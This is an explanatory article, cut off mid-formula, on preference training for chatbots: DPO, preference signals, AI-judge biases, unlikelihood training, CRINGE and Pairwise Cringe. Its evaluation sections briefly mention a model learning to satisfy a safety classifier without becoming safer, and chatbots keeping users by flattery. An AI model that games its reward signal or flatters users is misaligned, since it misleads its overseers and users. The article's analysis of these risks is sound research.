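# Which preference signals are most useful in iterative preference optimisation for dialogue models

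## What is iterative preference optimisation, and what counts as a preference signal?

Iterative preference optimisation trains dialogue models, the language models behind chatbots, in repeated rounds. In each round the model writes responses to a set of prompts, a person or a program judges them, and training makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. A preference signal is any information developers use in this training to tell better responses from worse ones, such as an annotator's choice between two answers, a user's thumbs-down or a score from another model.

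The method belongs to a family of techniques called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. These techniques use human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can read two answers and pick one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places preference training after a stage in which the model learns from examples to follow instructions. Many recent models then go through further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

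### From token probabilities to a reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. This product becomes very small for long responses, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the response's log-probability, which is about −2.4 for the three-token response. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy and write it as π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x.

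Training on preferences usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, but the data contain no examples of what to avoid. Some methods add bad examples directly. For example, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of bad tokens. More commonly, developers collect comparisons.

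To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

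Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The model is a simplification, because no set of single scores can represent a group of judges who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *RLHF Workflow*, a detailed recipe for training in rounds, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the model may not capture complex human preferences, but use it as a workable approximation.

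A reward model puts this idea into practice. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). The training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The finished reward model can score any number of new responses at little cost. That makes it attractive for training in rounds, where every round produces responses that no person has yet judged.

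### Direct preference optimisation

Classical RLHF uses the reward model as a target. It searches for the policy that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy usually taken at the end of SFT. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers, or drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly because its training data contained nothing like it.

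Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue this objective without reinforcement learning and without training a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective has an exact solution. For any reward function r, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

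In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But the equation also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

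The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training π_θ in place of π*, gives the DPO loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

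Here r̂(x, y) is β log(π_θ/π_ref), with both probabilities taken for response y to prompt x. The expression inside σ, the margin, measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. r̂ is an implicit reward, which is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

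Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred response's log-probability is 2 higher under the policy than under the reference model, while the rejected response's is 5 lower. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, and the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.40.

The loss in this example depends only on the gap of 7, so it would be the same if the preferred response had lost 3 and the rejected response had lost 10. The policy can also still favour the rejected response when the margin is positive. If the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30, the trained policy gives them −38 and −35, so it is still about twenty times more likely to write the rejected response.

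The gradient of the loss, the quantity that determines each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases the more wrong the policy's current ordering is. At the start of training it is 0.5 for every pair. In the worked example it has dropped to 0.33, and for a pair with a margin of −0.7 it would be 0.67, so training concentrates on the pairs the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate.

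β controls how far the policy has to travel. With β = 0.1 a margin of 0.7 takes a gap of 7 in log-probability, while with β = 0.5 a gap of 1.4 is enough. A larger β therefore keeps the policy nearer to the reference model.

### One round of training

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as a single pass over a fixed set of preference pairs. Later in 2023, in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues ran DPO a second time on fresh responses from the newly trained model and called this iterative DPO.

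1. Sample a batch of prompts. Dong and colleagues used 20,000 in each of three rounds.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt with the current policy. Xu and colleagues generated 4. Dong and colleagues generated 16, at two settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are.
3. Judge the responses. Both teams scored them with a reward model.
4. Form preference pairs. The usual rule takes the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and discards the rest. Dong and colleagues also dropped a prompt when the two were identical.
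5. Train the policy on the new pairs, often together with the pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Choose the reference model for the next round. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model throughout, which ties every round to the same starting point. The alternative is to promote the newest policy to reference model. The penalty then restarts from zero and the policy can move further.

Iteration is useful because a fixed dataset covers only a small part of what a model might write. As training changes the model, preference judgements on its earlier responses provide little information about the ones it now produces. The shift can be large. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic training run in which the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the starting model's exceeded e²⁵ on average.

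Some alternatives to DPO train directly on reward scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response according to its reward, and limits the size of each update to prevent sudden large changes in the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it does not need the extra model that PPO uses to predict rewards. Lambert, in an edition of November 2026, interprets the published comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than such methods, but still recommends that most practitioners start with it because it is simple and performs well.

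### How preference signals differ

Step 3 of the round conceals most of the choices, because "judge the responses" can mean very different things. Signals vary along four lines.

Preference signals differ in who or what does the judging. Paid annotators follow written instructions, while users of a live product react as they please. Reward models and AI judges (language models prompted to score or compare responses) can replace human judges at much lower cost. In some domains, an ordinary program can check whether a response meets a requirement, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or every sentence of a poem starts with the letter the user asked for. Some user judgements are implicit. Lambert mentions the time a person spends on a page, closing the tab and repeating a question, and warns that developers seldom examine how such proxies behave once a model trains on them.

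Judgements also take different forms. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates point-wise feedback, which labels one response, from pair-wise feedback, which compares two. The simplest point-wise label is binary, such as a thumbs up or down, and a rating from 1 to 5 is finer. In pair-wise feedback, annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight steps. Richer forms include a corrected version of the response, a written comment, or labels on individual words. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either one accurately. However, a comparison shows only which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

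Teams may collect a preference signal in one form and train the model on another. Early RLHF projects gathered comparisons on an eight-step scale and reduced them to a win or loss before training. The builders of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, converted ratings to pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Xu and colleagues converted pairs to binary feedback by marking every preferred response good and every rejected one bad. Each conversion loses information or adds an assumption. In the last case, a fairly good answer that lost to an excellent one is labelled bad.

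On-policy data are responses written by the current model, while off-policy data come from other models, earlier versions or people. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the data for each update come from the policy as it stands at that update. Writers on preference training use the term more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) includes pairs from the policy under training "or a recent checkpoint thereof", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. The looser sense fits iterative DPO because the policy changes with the first training step of a round, while the round's remaining pairs still come from the previous version. Strictly on-policy data are also more expensive, since a judge must be available throughout training. Generating and judging a large batch at the start of each round reduces that expense, but the responses become less current as the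 policy changes.

A judgement can cover a single reply or a whole conversation. Annotators usually judge the last reply, with the earlier turns as context. When they judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they preferred. A judgement on the whole conversation can capture things that no single reply shows, such as a chatbot repeatedly forgetting what the user told it. However, a low rating for a twenty-turn conversation does not show which turn went wrong.

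The table places five common signals on these lines.

| Signal | Who judges | Form | Whose responses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Paid annotator | Comparison | The current model's, or a pool from several models | Usually the last reply |
| Thumbs up or down | User | Binary feedback | The live model's | One reply |
| Best and worst of several samples | Reward model | Scores, converted to a pair | The current model's | One reply |
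| Rewritten answer | Annotator or user | Correction | A model's original and a person's revision | One reply |
| Leaving, or asking again | User, without intending to judge | Behaviour | The live model's | A reply or the whole conversation |

### How researchers measure the result

Claims that one preference signal is better than another depend on how the trained model's quality is measured, and each of the usual measures has a known fault.

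The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. It is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Xu and colleagues reported win rates against Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a far stronger opponent, so a 50% win rate there indicates a much better model. The choice of judge matters as much. Most of this research uses an AI judge, which can change its verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o compare the responses of 15 models with a baseline's on AlpacaEval's prompts, once in each order, and had to discard 58.3% of the comparisons because the two verdicts disagreed. Some of these were near-ties with no stable preference. Averaging over both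 orders removes the systematic bias towards one position, but small differences in win rate remain quite noisy.

AI judges also tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, the paper uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation between the benchmark and human votes on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

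The correction adjusts for length but not for the judge's other preferences. Dong and colleagues found that the same model scored 31.3% or 37.2% on the length-controlled measure depending on how they configured the GPT-4 judge. They could also raise the score to 44.8%, but with a large drop on academic benchmarks. Lambert recalls a series of papers from this period in which small models matched or beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but few people went on to use those models. A gain of a few points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence on its own that one signal is better than another, especially when a similar AI judge supplied the training signal.

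MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and role-play, and GPT-4 usually grades each answer out of ten. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Its main weakness is that it separates models poorly, because it has few questions and absolute grades can miss subtle differences. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a single pass of offline DPO raised the SFT model's length-controlled win rate from 10.2% to 22.5%, while its MT-Bench score rose from 7.69 to 8.17. GPT-4 can also misjudge reasoning. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one.

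Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges favour padding, by adding a reworded copy of a list to the answer that already contained it. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Newer judges still have this problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for long answers differs between model families, so a correction that suits one provider's judge may not suit another's.

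Older dialogue research relied on word-overlap F1, which combines the fraction of a response's words that appear in a human-written reference answer with the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the response. F1 is easy to compute and needs no judge. But an open question has many good answers that share few words with any one reference, and F1 can miss glaring faults. In Xu and colleagues' repetition experiment, the SFT model repeated about 15 three-word strings per response and had an F1 of 0.1165. One round of training with the CRINGE loss, which lowers the probability of each bad token relative to a more likely alternative, cut the repeats to about one per response, yet F1 fell slightly to 0.1125.

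Human comparison, in which people choose between two models' responses, is still the standard for checking automatic measures. It is slow and expensive, so samples are usually small, and the results reflect people's own tastes. Dubois and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's voters may reward surface features over qualities harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

Companies with a live product can run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to one of two versions of the chatbot and compare what the users do, such as how long they talk or whether they come back the next day. This is the only one of these measures that records real use, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. However, people may return to a chatbot because it is helpful or because it flatters them, and counting return visits doesn't reveal which.

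## How can a dialogue model be trained to avoid bad responses?

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good responses. Each training step raises the probability of the next token in the example and slightly lowers that of every other token, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, point out that this treats tokens that would be mistakes at that position, such as a word the model has just used, the same as thousands of irrelevant ones. Training may therefore not lower the probability of these mistakes enough, and a model that imitates good dialogue well on average can still repeat or contradict itself.

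To train a dialogue model to avoid bad responses, researchers add a second term to the loss that acts on bad tokens. The exact form of that term matters, because two formulas can both lower the probability of a bad token, yet one can produce a usable chatbot and the other a chatbot that outputs gibberish.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed the unlikelihood loss. At each position t it takes a set of bad tokens C_t and adds up

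$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}^t = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where x_{<t} is the text so far. A bad token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes only 0.01. Training minimises this term, multiplied by a weight α, together with the usual loss that raises the probability of the correct next token.

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop a language model from repeating itself. They trained it on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. About 44% of the four-word strings in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. They first changed the training to penalise every earlier word in the passage except the correct next one, which cut the figure to 28%. They then had the model write its own continuations and trained it for 1,500 updates,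 penalising each word in a repeated string. This cut the figure to 5.8%, or 1.3% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers found the new model's continuations more natural than the original's in 82% of comparisons.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, took the method to dialogue. They gave each bad token its own scale β(c), so that the penalty could vary with the seriousness of the fault:

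$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t} \sum_{c \in C_t} \beta(c)\, \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

They then chose C_t and β(c) to suit three different faults, starting from a model that had learned from 2.2 billion Reddit comments.

The first fault was repetition, either within a reply or by copying from the conversation. On ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk between people with assigned personas, training that penalised the model's own repeats cut copied strings from 11.3% to 3.5% and repeats within a reply from 2.1% to 0.2%. On ELI5, which asks for long answers to questions, penalising repeats within the answer cut them from 62% to 5.5%. F1 rose from 0.13 to about 0.18, and evaluators preferred the new model's answers by a statistically significant margin in 150 trials. However, penalising one kind of repetition could increase the other. In conversations based on Wikipedia passages,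 penalising only copying cut it from 44% to 23%, but repeats within a reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

The second fault was overuse of common words. The most common words made up 49% of the model's text in ConvAI2, compared with 40% of human text. Li and colleagues scaled the penalty on each word by how much more often the model used it than people did. The share fell to 43% with α = 100 and matched the human figure with α = 1,000, but at the higher setting F1 dropped from 0.199 to 0.174 and perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. When people compared whole conversations, they significantly preferred models with the penalty as partners for a long chat.

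Unlike the first two faults, contradiction can't be detected with a simple count, so Li and colleagues used about 110,000 human-labelled training examples in which a sentence contradicts an earlier one. They treated every token of the contradicting sentence as bad. To test the result, they gave the model an earlier sentence and checked whether it ranked a neutral or a contradictory continuation as more likely. The original model favoured the neutral sentence only 18% of the time, probably because contradictions share so many words with the sentence they contradict. Unlikelihood training raised this to 78%. With full dialogues as context, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. For example, after a speaker said they did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9, while that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4. The test measures how the model ranks sentences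 that others wrote, so it doesn't show how often the model contradicts itself in conversation.

### Two ways to lower a probability

Ordinary training maximises log p for good tokens, so a more obvious way to make bad tokens less likely is to minimise log p for them. This differs from unlikelihood training in how strongly it lowers their probability.

A language model first gives every token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If s_b is the logit of the bad token and p_b its probability, then p_b changes at a rate of p_b(1 − p_b) as s_b changes. The slopes of the two losses follow directly:

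$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_b}\big[-\log(1-p_b)\big] = \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{1-p_b} = p_b, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s_b}\big[\log p_b\big] = \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{p_b} = 1-p_b$$

Training moves the logit down in proportion to the slope.

| Probability of the bad token | Downward push from −log(1 − p) | Downward push from log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

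Minimising the unlikelihood loss and minimising log p push equally hard against a bad token when its probability p is 0.5. As p falls, the unlikelihood push shrinks towards zero, while the push from log p approaches its maximum. The unlikelihood loss also cannot fall below 0, whereas log p has no lower bound and drops from −4.6 when p is 0.01 to −9.2 when p is 0.0001.

Both losses also raise the logits of all the other tokens. These upward pushes add up to the downward push on the penalised token, and each token's share is proportional to its current probability. Suppose a chatbot has said it dislikes running and is now completing "I … running". It gives "love" a probability of 0.50, "hate" 0.30 and "avoid" 0.15, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.05. If one step moves each logit by the size of its push, "love" falls to 0.33, "hate" rises to 0.43 and "avoid" to 0.19, and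 the rest stay at about 0.05. Most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely, which in this example are good ones.

Suppose training has already worked, and the probabilities are 0.01 for "love", 0.60 for "hate", 0.30 for "avoid" and 0.09 for the rest. An unlikelihood step changes almost nothing. A step on log p lowers "love" to 0.002, but it also raises "hate" to 0.69, lowers "avoid" to 0.25 and cuts the rest by about a third. Most of the probability that "hate" gains comes from words other than "love". After five such steps, "hate" is at about 0.97, and the model has almost stopped using "avoid", which nobody labelled as bad.

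In real training, each change to the model's weights affects many positions at once, and other terms in the loss counteract it. But the example shows that log p is the riskier choice because it mostly penalises tokens that the model would hardly ever have chosen, and it also changes the probabilities of tokens that nobody objected to.

### The baseline in the DPO paper

This difference explains why a 2023 report by Rafailov and colleagues seems to contradict the gains that Li and colleagues had measured in dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline that they called unlikelihood, citing Welleck and colleagues. They used the baseline in an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because it produced "generally meaningless responses". In one sample, the model summarises a forum post about a relationship with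 the word "girl" followed by "when", repeated dozens of times.

However, the baseline used a different loss, which maximised log p of the preferred response and minimised log p of the rejected one, without the term −log(1 − p). Rafailov and colleagues attributed the failure to "unconstrained likelihood minimization", which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Their result is evidence against minimising log p without a constraint, but it provides little evidence about the loss that Welleck and colleagues proposed.

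DPO also lowers log p of the rejected response, but the weight in its gradient limits the decrease. Rafailov and colleagues cite the same gibberish samples to show what happens without that weight.

Other limits on how far training lowers the probability of bad responses can also work. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) wrote a list of 500 hostile replies, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that would make the model assign one of them a high probability. When the search succeeded, they lowered the log-probability of that reply, stopping as soon as it no longer met the search criterion. They also kept training the model on ordinary dialogue. On a dataset of technical support chats, the share of listed replies that the search could trigger fell from 16.4% to 0%. For 500 similar replies that the model had not trained against, it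 fell from 12.6% to 2%. Perplexity barely changed, from 59.5 to 60.4.

He and Glass found that penalising hostile replies lowered the probability of common words so much that the model sometimes failed to predict them in normal text, especially when the weight on ordinary dialogue was small. They therefore exempted six frequent words, including "you" and "are", and the token that ends a reply. In "i hate you", for instance, they penalised only "hate". They also used negative training against stock replies like "I don't know", which could account for about 30% of a model's output, by penalising any reply whose recent frequency passed a threshold. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* that this kind of training can lead to rare but meaningless replies instead, so the freed probability may not go to better ones.

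Unlikelihood training can also fill a model's text with ungrammatical repetitions. To avoid this when reproducing the version that trains on a model's own continuations, Jiang and colleagues had to use a tenth of the learning rate they used for other methods. The formulas explain the difference in outcomes, but no direct comparison confirms this explanation, because Rafailov and colleagues did not run the true unlikelihood loss alongside their baseline.

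### CRINGE: contrasting a bad token with a likely alternative

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens but doesn't specify what should replace them. Jiang and colleagues argue that it also raises the probability of irrelevant tokens. This is true of the unlikelihood term alone, but in the original setting each position also has a correct next token, and the usual likelihood loss lowers the probability of all the others. Welleck and colleagues had already shown that when the unlikelihood term has weight α = 1, the uninvolved tokens gain probability only if the bad token's probability is above 0.5. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) objects that above this threshold, the gradient on the correct token grows as that token's probability rises, when it should shrink. The gradient still points in the right direction, so the objection concerns the size of the updates.

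The criticism is stronger when the training example is an entire bad reply, because there is then no correct token at the same position to offset the probability gained by all the other tokens. Penalising several tokens at one position can also make one of them more likely. If one of two bad tokens has a probability above 0.5, lowering it frees so much probability that the combined loss pushes the other one up.

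Jiang and colleagues used a loss that contrasts each bad token directly with the correct one. It lowers the bad token's logit, raises the correct token's logit, and leaves the logits of irrelevant tokens alone. With a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, it reduced repeated four-token strings from 51% to 0.8%, while the best version of unlikelihood training reached 14%. However, it also raised perplexity, slightly on standard 512-token passages (from 18.0 to 18.7) but much more on 50-token passages (from 26 to 64).

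This approach requires a known correct token for every bad one. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply supplies no such thing. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, solved this by taking the alternative from the model's own predictions. The name stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". For each token of a bad reply, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the reply up to that point, and collect its k highest-scoring next tokens, leaving out the bad one. Adolphs and colleagues used k = 5 in their safety and contradiction experiments.
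2. Draw one of these at random, with the likelier ones drawn more often. Call its logit s₊.
3. Apply the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_b}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s_b - s_+}\big)$$

Good replies receive the ordinary likelihood loss, and a weight α sets how much the bad replies count. Training lowers the bad token's logit by p_b/(p_b + p₊), where p_b and p₊ are the probabilities of the bad token and the alternative token, raises the alternative's logit by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

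In the running example, suppose the token drawn is "hate". The push is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30), or about 0.63. One step lowers "love" from 0.50 to 0.26 and raises "hate" from 0.30 to 0.55, while "avoid" and the rest hardly change. When "love" reaches 0.01 and "hate" 0.60, the push is under 0.02. The push in CRINGE therefore shrinks as the bad token becomes less likely, as it does in unlikelihood training, but CRINGE also controls which token gains probability.

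CRINGE depends on the model having decent alternatives. If the five most likely tokens after "I" all lead to a contradiction, CRINGE still promotes one of them. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is already good enough to offer reasonable candidates. They saw improvements with models of 400 million and about 3 billion parameters, but did not systematically study how a model's quality affects the method.

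### CRINGE on safety, contradiction and open dialogue

Adolphs and colleagues tested CRINGE in rounds. They trained a model on labelled good and bad examples, had it write new replies to the training prompts, labelled these replies with a classifier, added them to the data and trained again. The classifier acts as a simple reward model with binary feedback.

The safety experiment used toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions as prompts. Chatbots trained on Reddit tend to answer such comments with toxic replies, because people do. The contradiction experiment used dialogues in which people had labelled replies as consistent or inconsistent with what came before. Both experiments started from BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot from Meta. The third experiment used its larger successor, BlenderBot 2, and about 22,000 open-ended conversations in which people had marked each of the chatbot's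 replies as good or bad.

| Model | Safe replies, main classifier | Safe replies, separate tool | Replies without contradiction | F1 in open dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 77.2% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

Unlikelihood training accounts for most of the improvement in every column. It also raised F1 on ordinary small talk from 15.9 to 16.5 in the safety experiment, so it showed no sign of the gibberish that Rafailov and colleagues saw. CRINGE adds a gain that is largest for safety and very small in open dialogue.

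The classifier that labelled the second round's training data also scored the final model, so the model could have learned to score well on that classifier without becoming safer. Adolphs and colleagues therefore measured safety again with the Perspective API, a separate toxicity detector. It gave the starting model a much higher safety score, which reduces the total gain from about 40 percentage points to 23, but the ranking of these four models did not change. The second round still improved the score, from 97.5% to 99.9%, so the gain was not just an effect of reusing the classifier. The check gives less support to the claim that CRINGE beats every rival, because DIRECTOR, an earlier method that adds a second output layer to judge each token as the model writes, scored 100% on the Perspective API, compared with 95.2% on the main classifier.

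Both tools detect toxic language, so a polite change of subject passes. In one sample, the trained model answers an obscene message by saying it is sorry the user feels that way and that it has a cat. This reply is safe but not good conversation. F1 on small talk was slightly higher after two rounds than at the start, which suggests that normal chat did not get much worse.

In open dialogue, the second round raised test-set F1 from 17.5 to 18.0 on topics that appeared in training. On new topics, F1 fell from 18.4 to 17.8, below the 18.5 of plain unlikelihood training, and perplexity worsened from 9.6 to 11.6. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. The F1 differences are all less than one point, and F1 is a weak measure, but the results suggest that a second round helps most where the fault is narrow and a classifier can recognise it reliably.

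### Pairwise Cringe

Unlikelihood training and CRINGE both need to know which replies are bad, but a preference pair only ranks two responses. Xu and colleagues adapted CRINGE to pairs by adding a gate that reduces the training signal once the model clearly favours the preferred response. The gate depends on the margin M between the log-probabilities of the two responses:

$$M = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x), \qquad g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)$$

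$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g \cdot \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_w) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l)\big]$$

L_CE is the ordinary likelihood loss. When the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one, M is negative and the gate is relatively open. As M grows, the gate closes. The constant b sets the margin at which it is half closed, and τ sets how gradually it closes.

Training can lower the loss in two ways. It can close the gate by widening the margin between the whole responses, as in DPO, or shrink the terms in the brackets token by token, as in CRINGE. Unlike DPO, this loss uses no reference model, and Xu and colleagues found no sign of degradation without one.

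The gate's formula uses the log-probability of the entire response, but Xu and colleagues' published code uses the average per token. For example, their first-round settings are b = −10 and τ = 10, and two 50-token responses might have average log-probabilities that differ by 0.5. With averages, the gate is 0.26 if the preferred response is more probable and 0.28 if the rejected one is, so it barely changes. With totals, the log-probabilities differ by 25, and the gate is 0.03 or 0.82, respectively. The right settings for a reimplementation therefore depend on whether it uses averages or totals.

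α worked best between 0.005 and 0.01, far below the values of 0.5 to 5 that Adolphs and colleagues tried for safety and contradiction. A likely reason is that rejected responses in preference data are often acceptable, so penalising each of their tokens heavily harms the model.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on repetition, a fault they could measure exactly. They had GPT-2 write a preferred version of each text, using a decoding method that blocks repeats, and a rejected version with at least one repeated three-word string. After one round, Pairwise Cringe cut repeats to 1.4 per response, nearly as few as binary CRINGE, and raised F1 to 0.1236, whereas binary CRINGE lowered it. DPO produced about as many repeats as Pairwise Cringe, close to the human level, with slightly lower F1. Pairwise Cringe also outperformed binary CRINGE on general instructions in the AlpacaFarm benchmark.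 These results suggest that the point at which training stops penalising bad responses matters as much as whether it contrasts tokens or whole responses.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Unlikelihood training is still a standard baseline. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses it, alongside supervised fine-tuning and DPO, as a baseline for teaching models to change their answer when a question contains "not". In that setup, unlikelihood training penalises the tokens of the answer that was correct before the negation.

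A more direct descendant deals with a familiar fault of modern chatbots, their stock phrases. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, found that Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters used the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. Their method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), starts by letting the model write. Whenever an overused phrase appears, a program returns to the phrase's first token and records several plausible alternatives. Training then requires each alternative's logit to exceed the bad token's by a margin m:

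$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,m - (s_+ - s_b)}\big)$$

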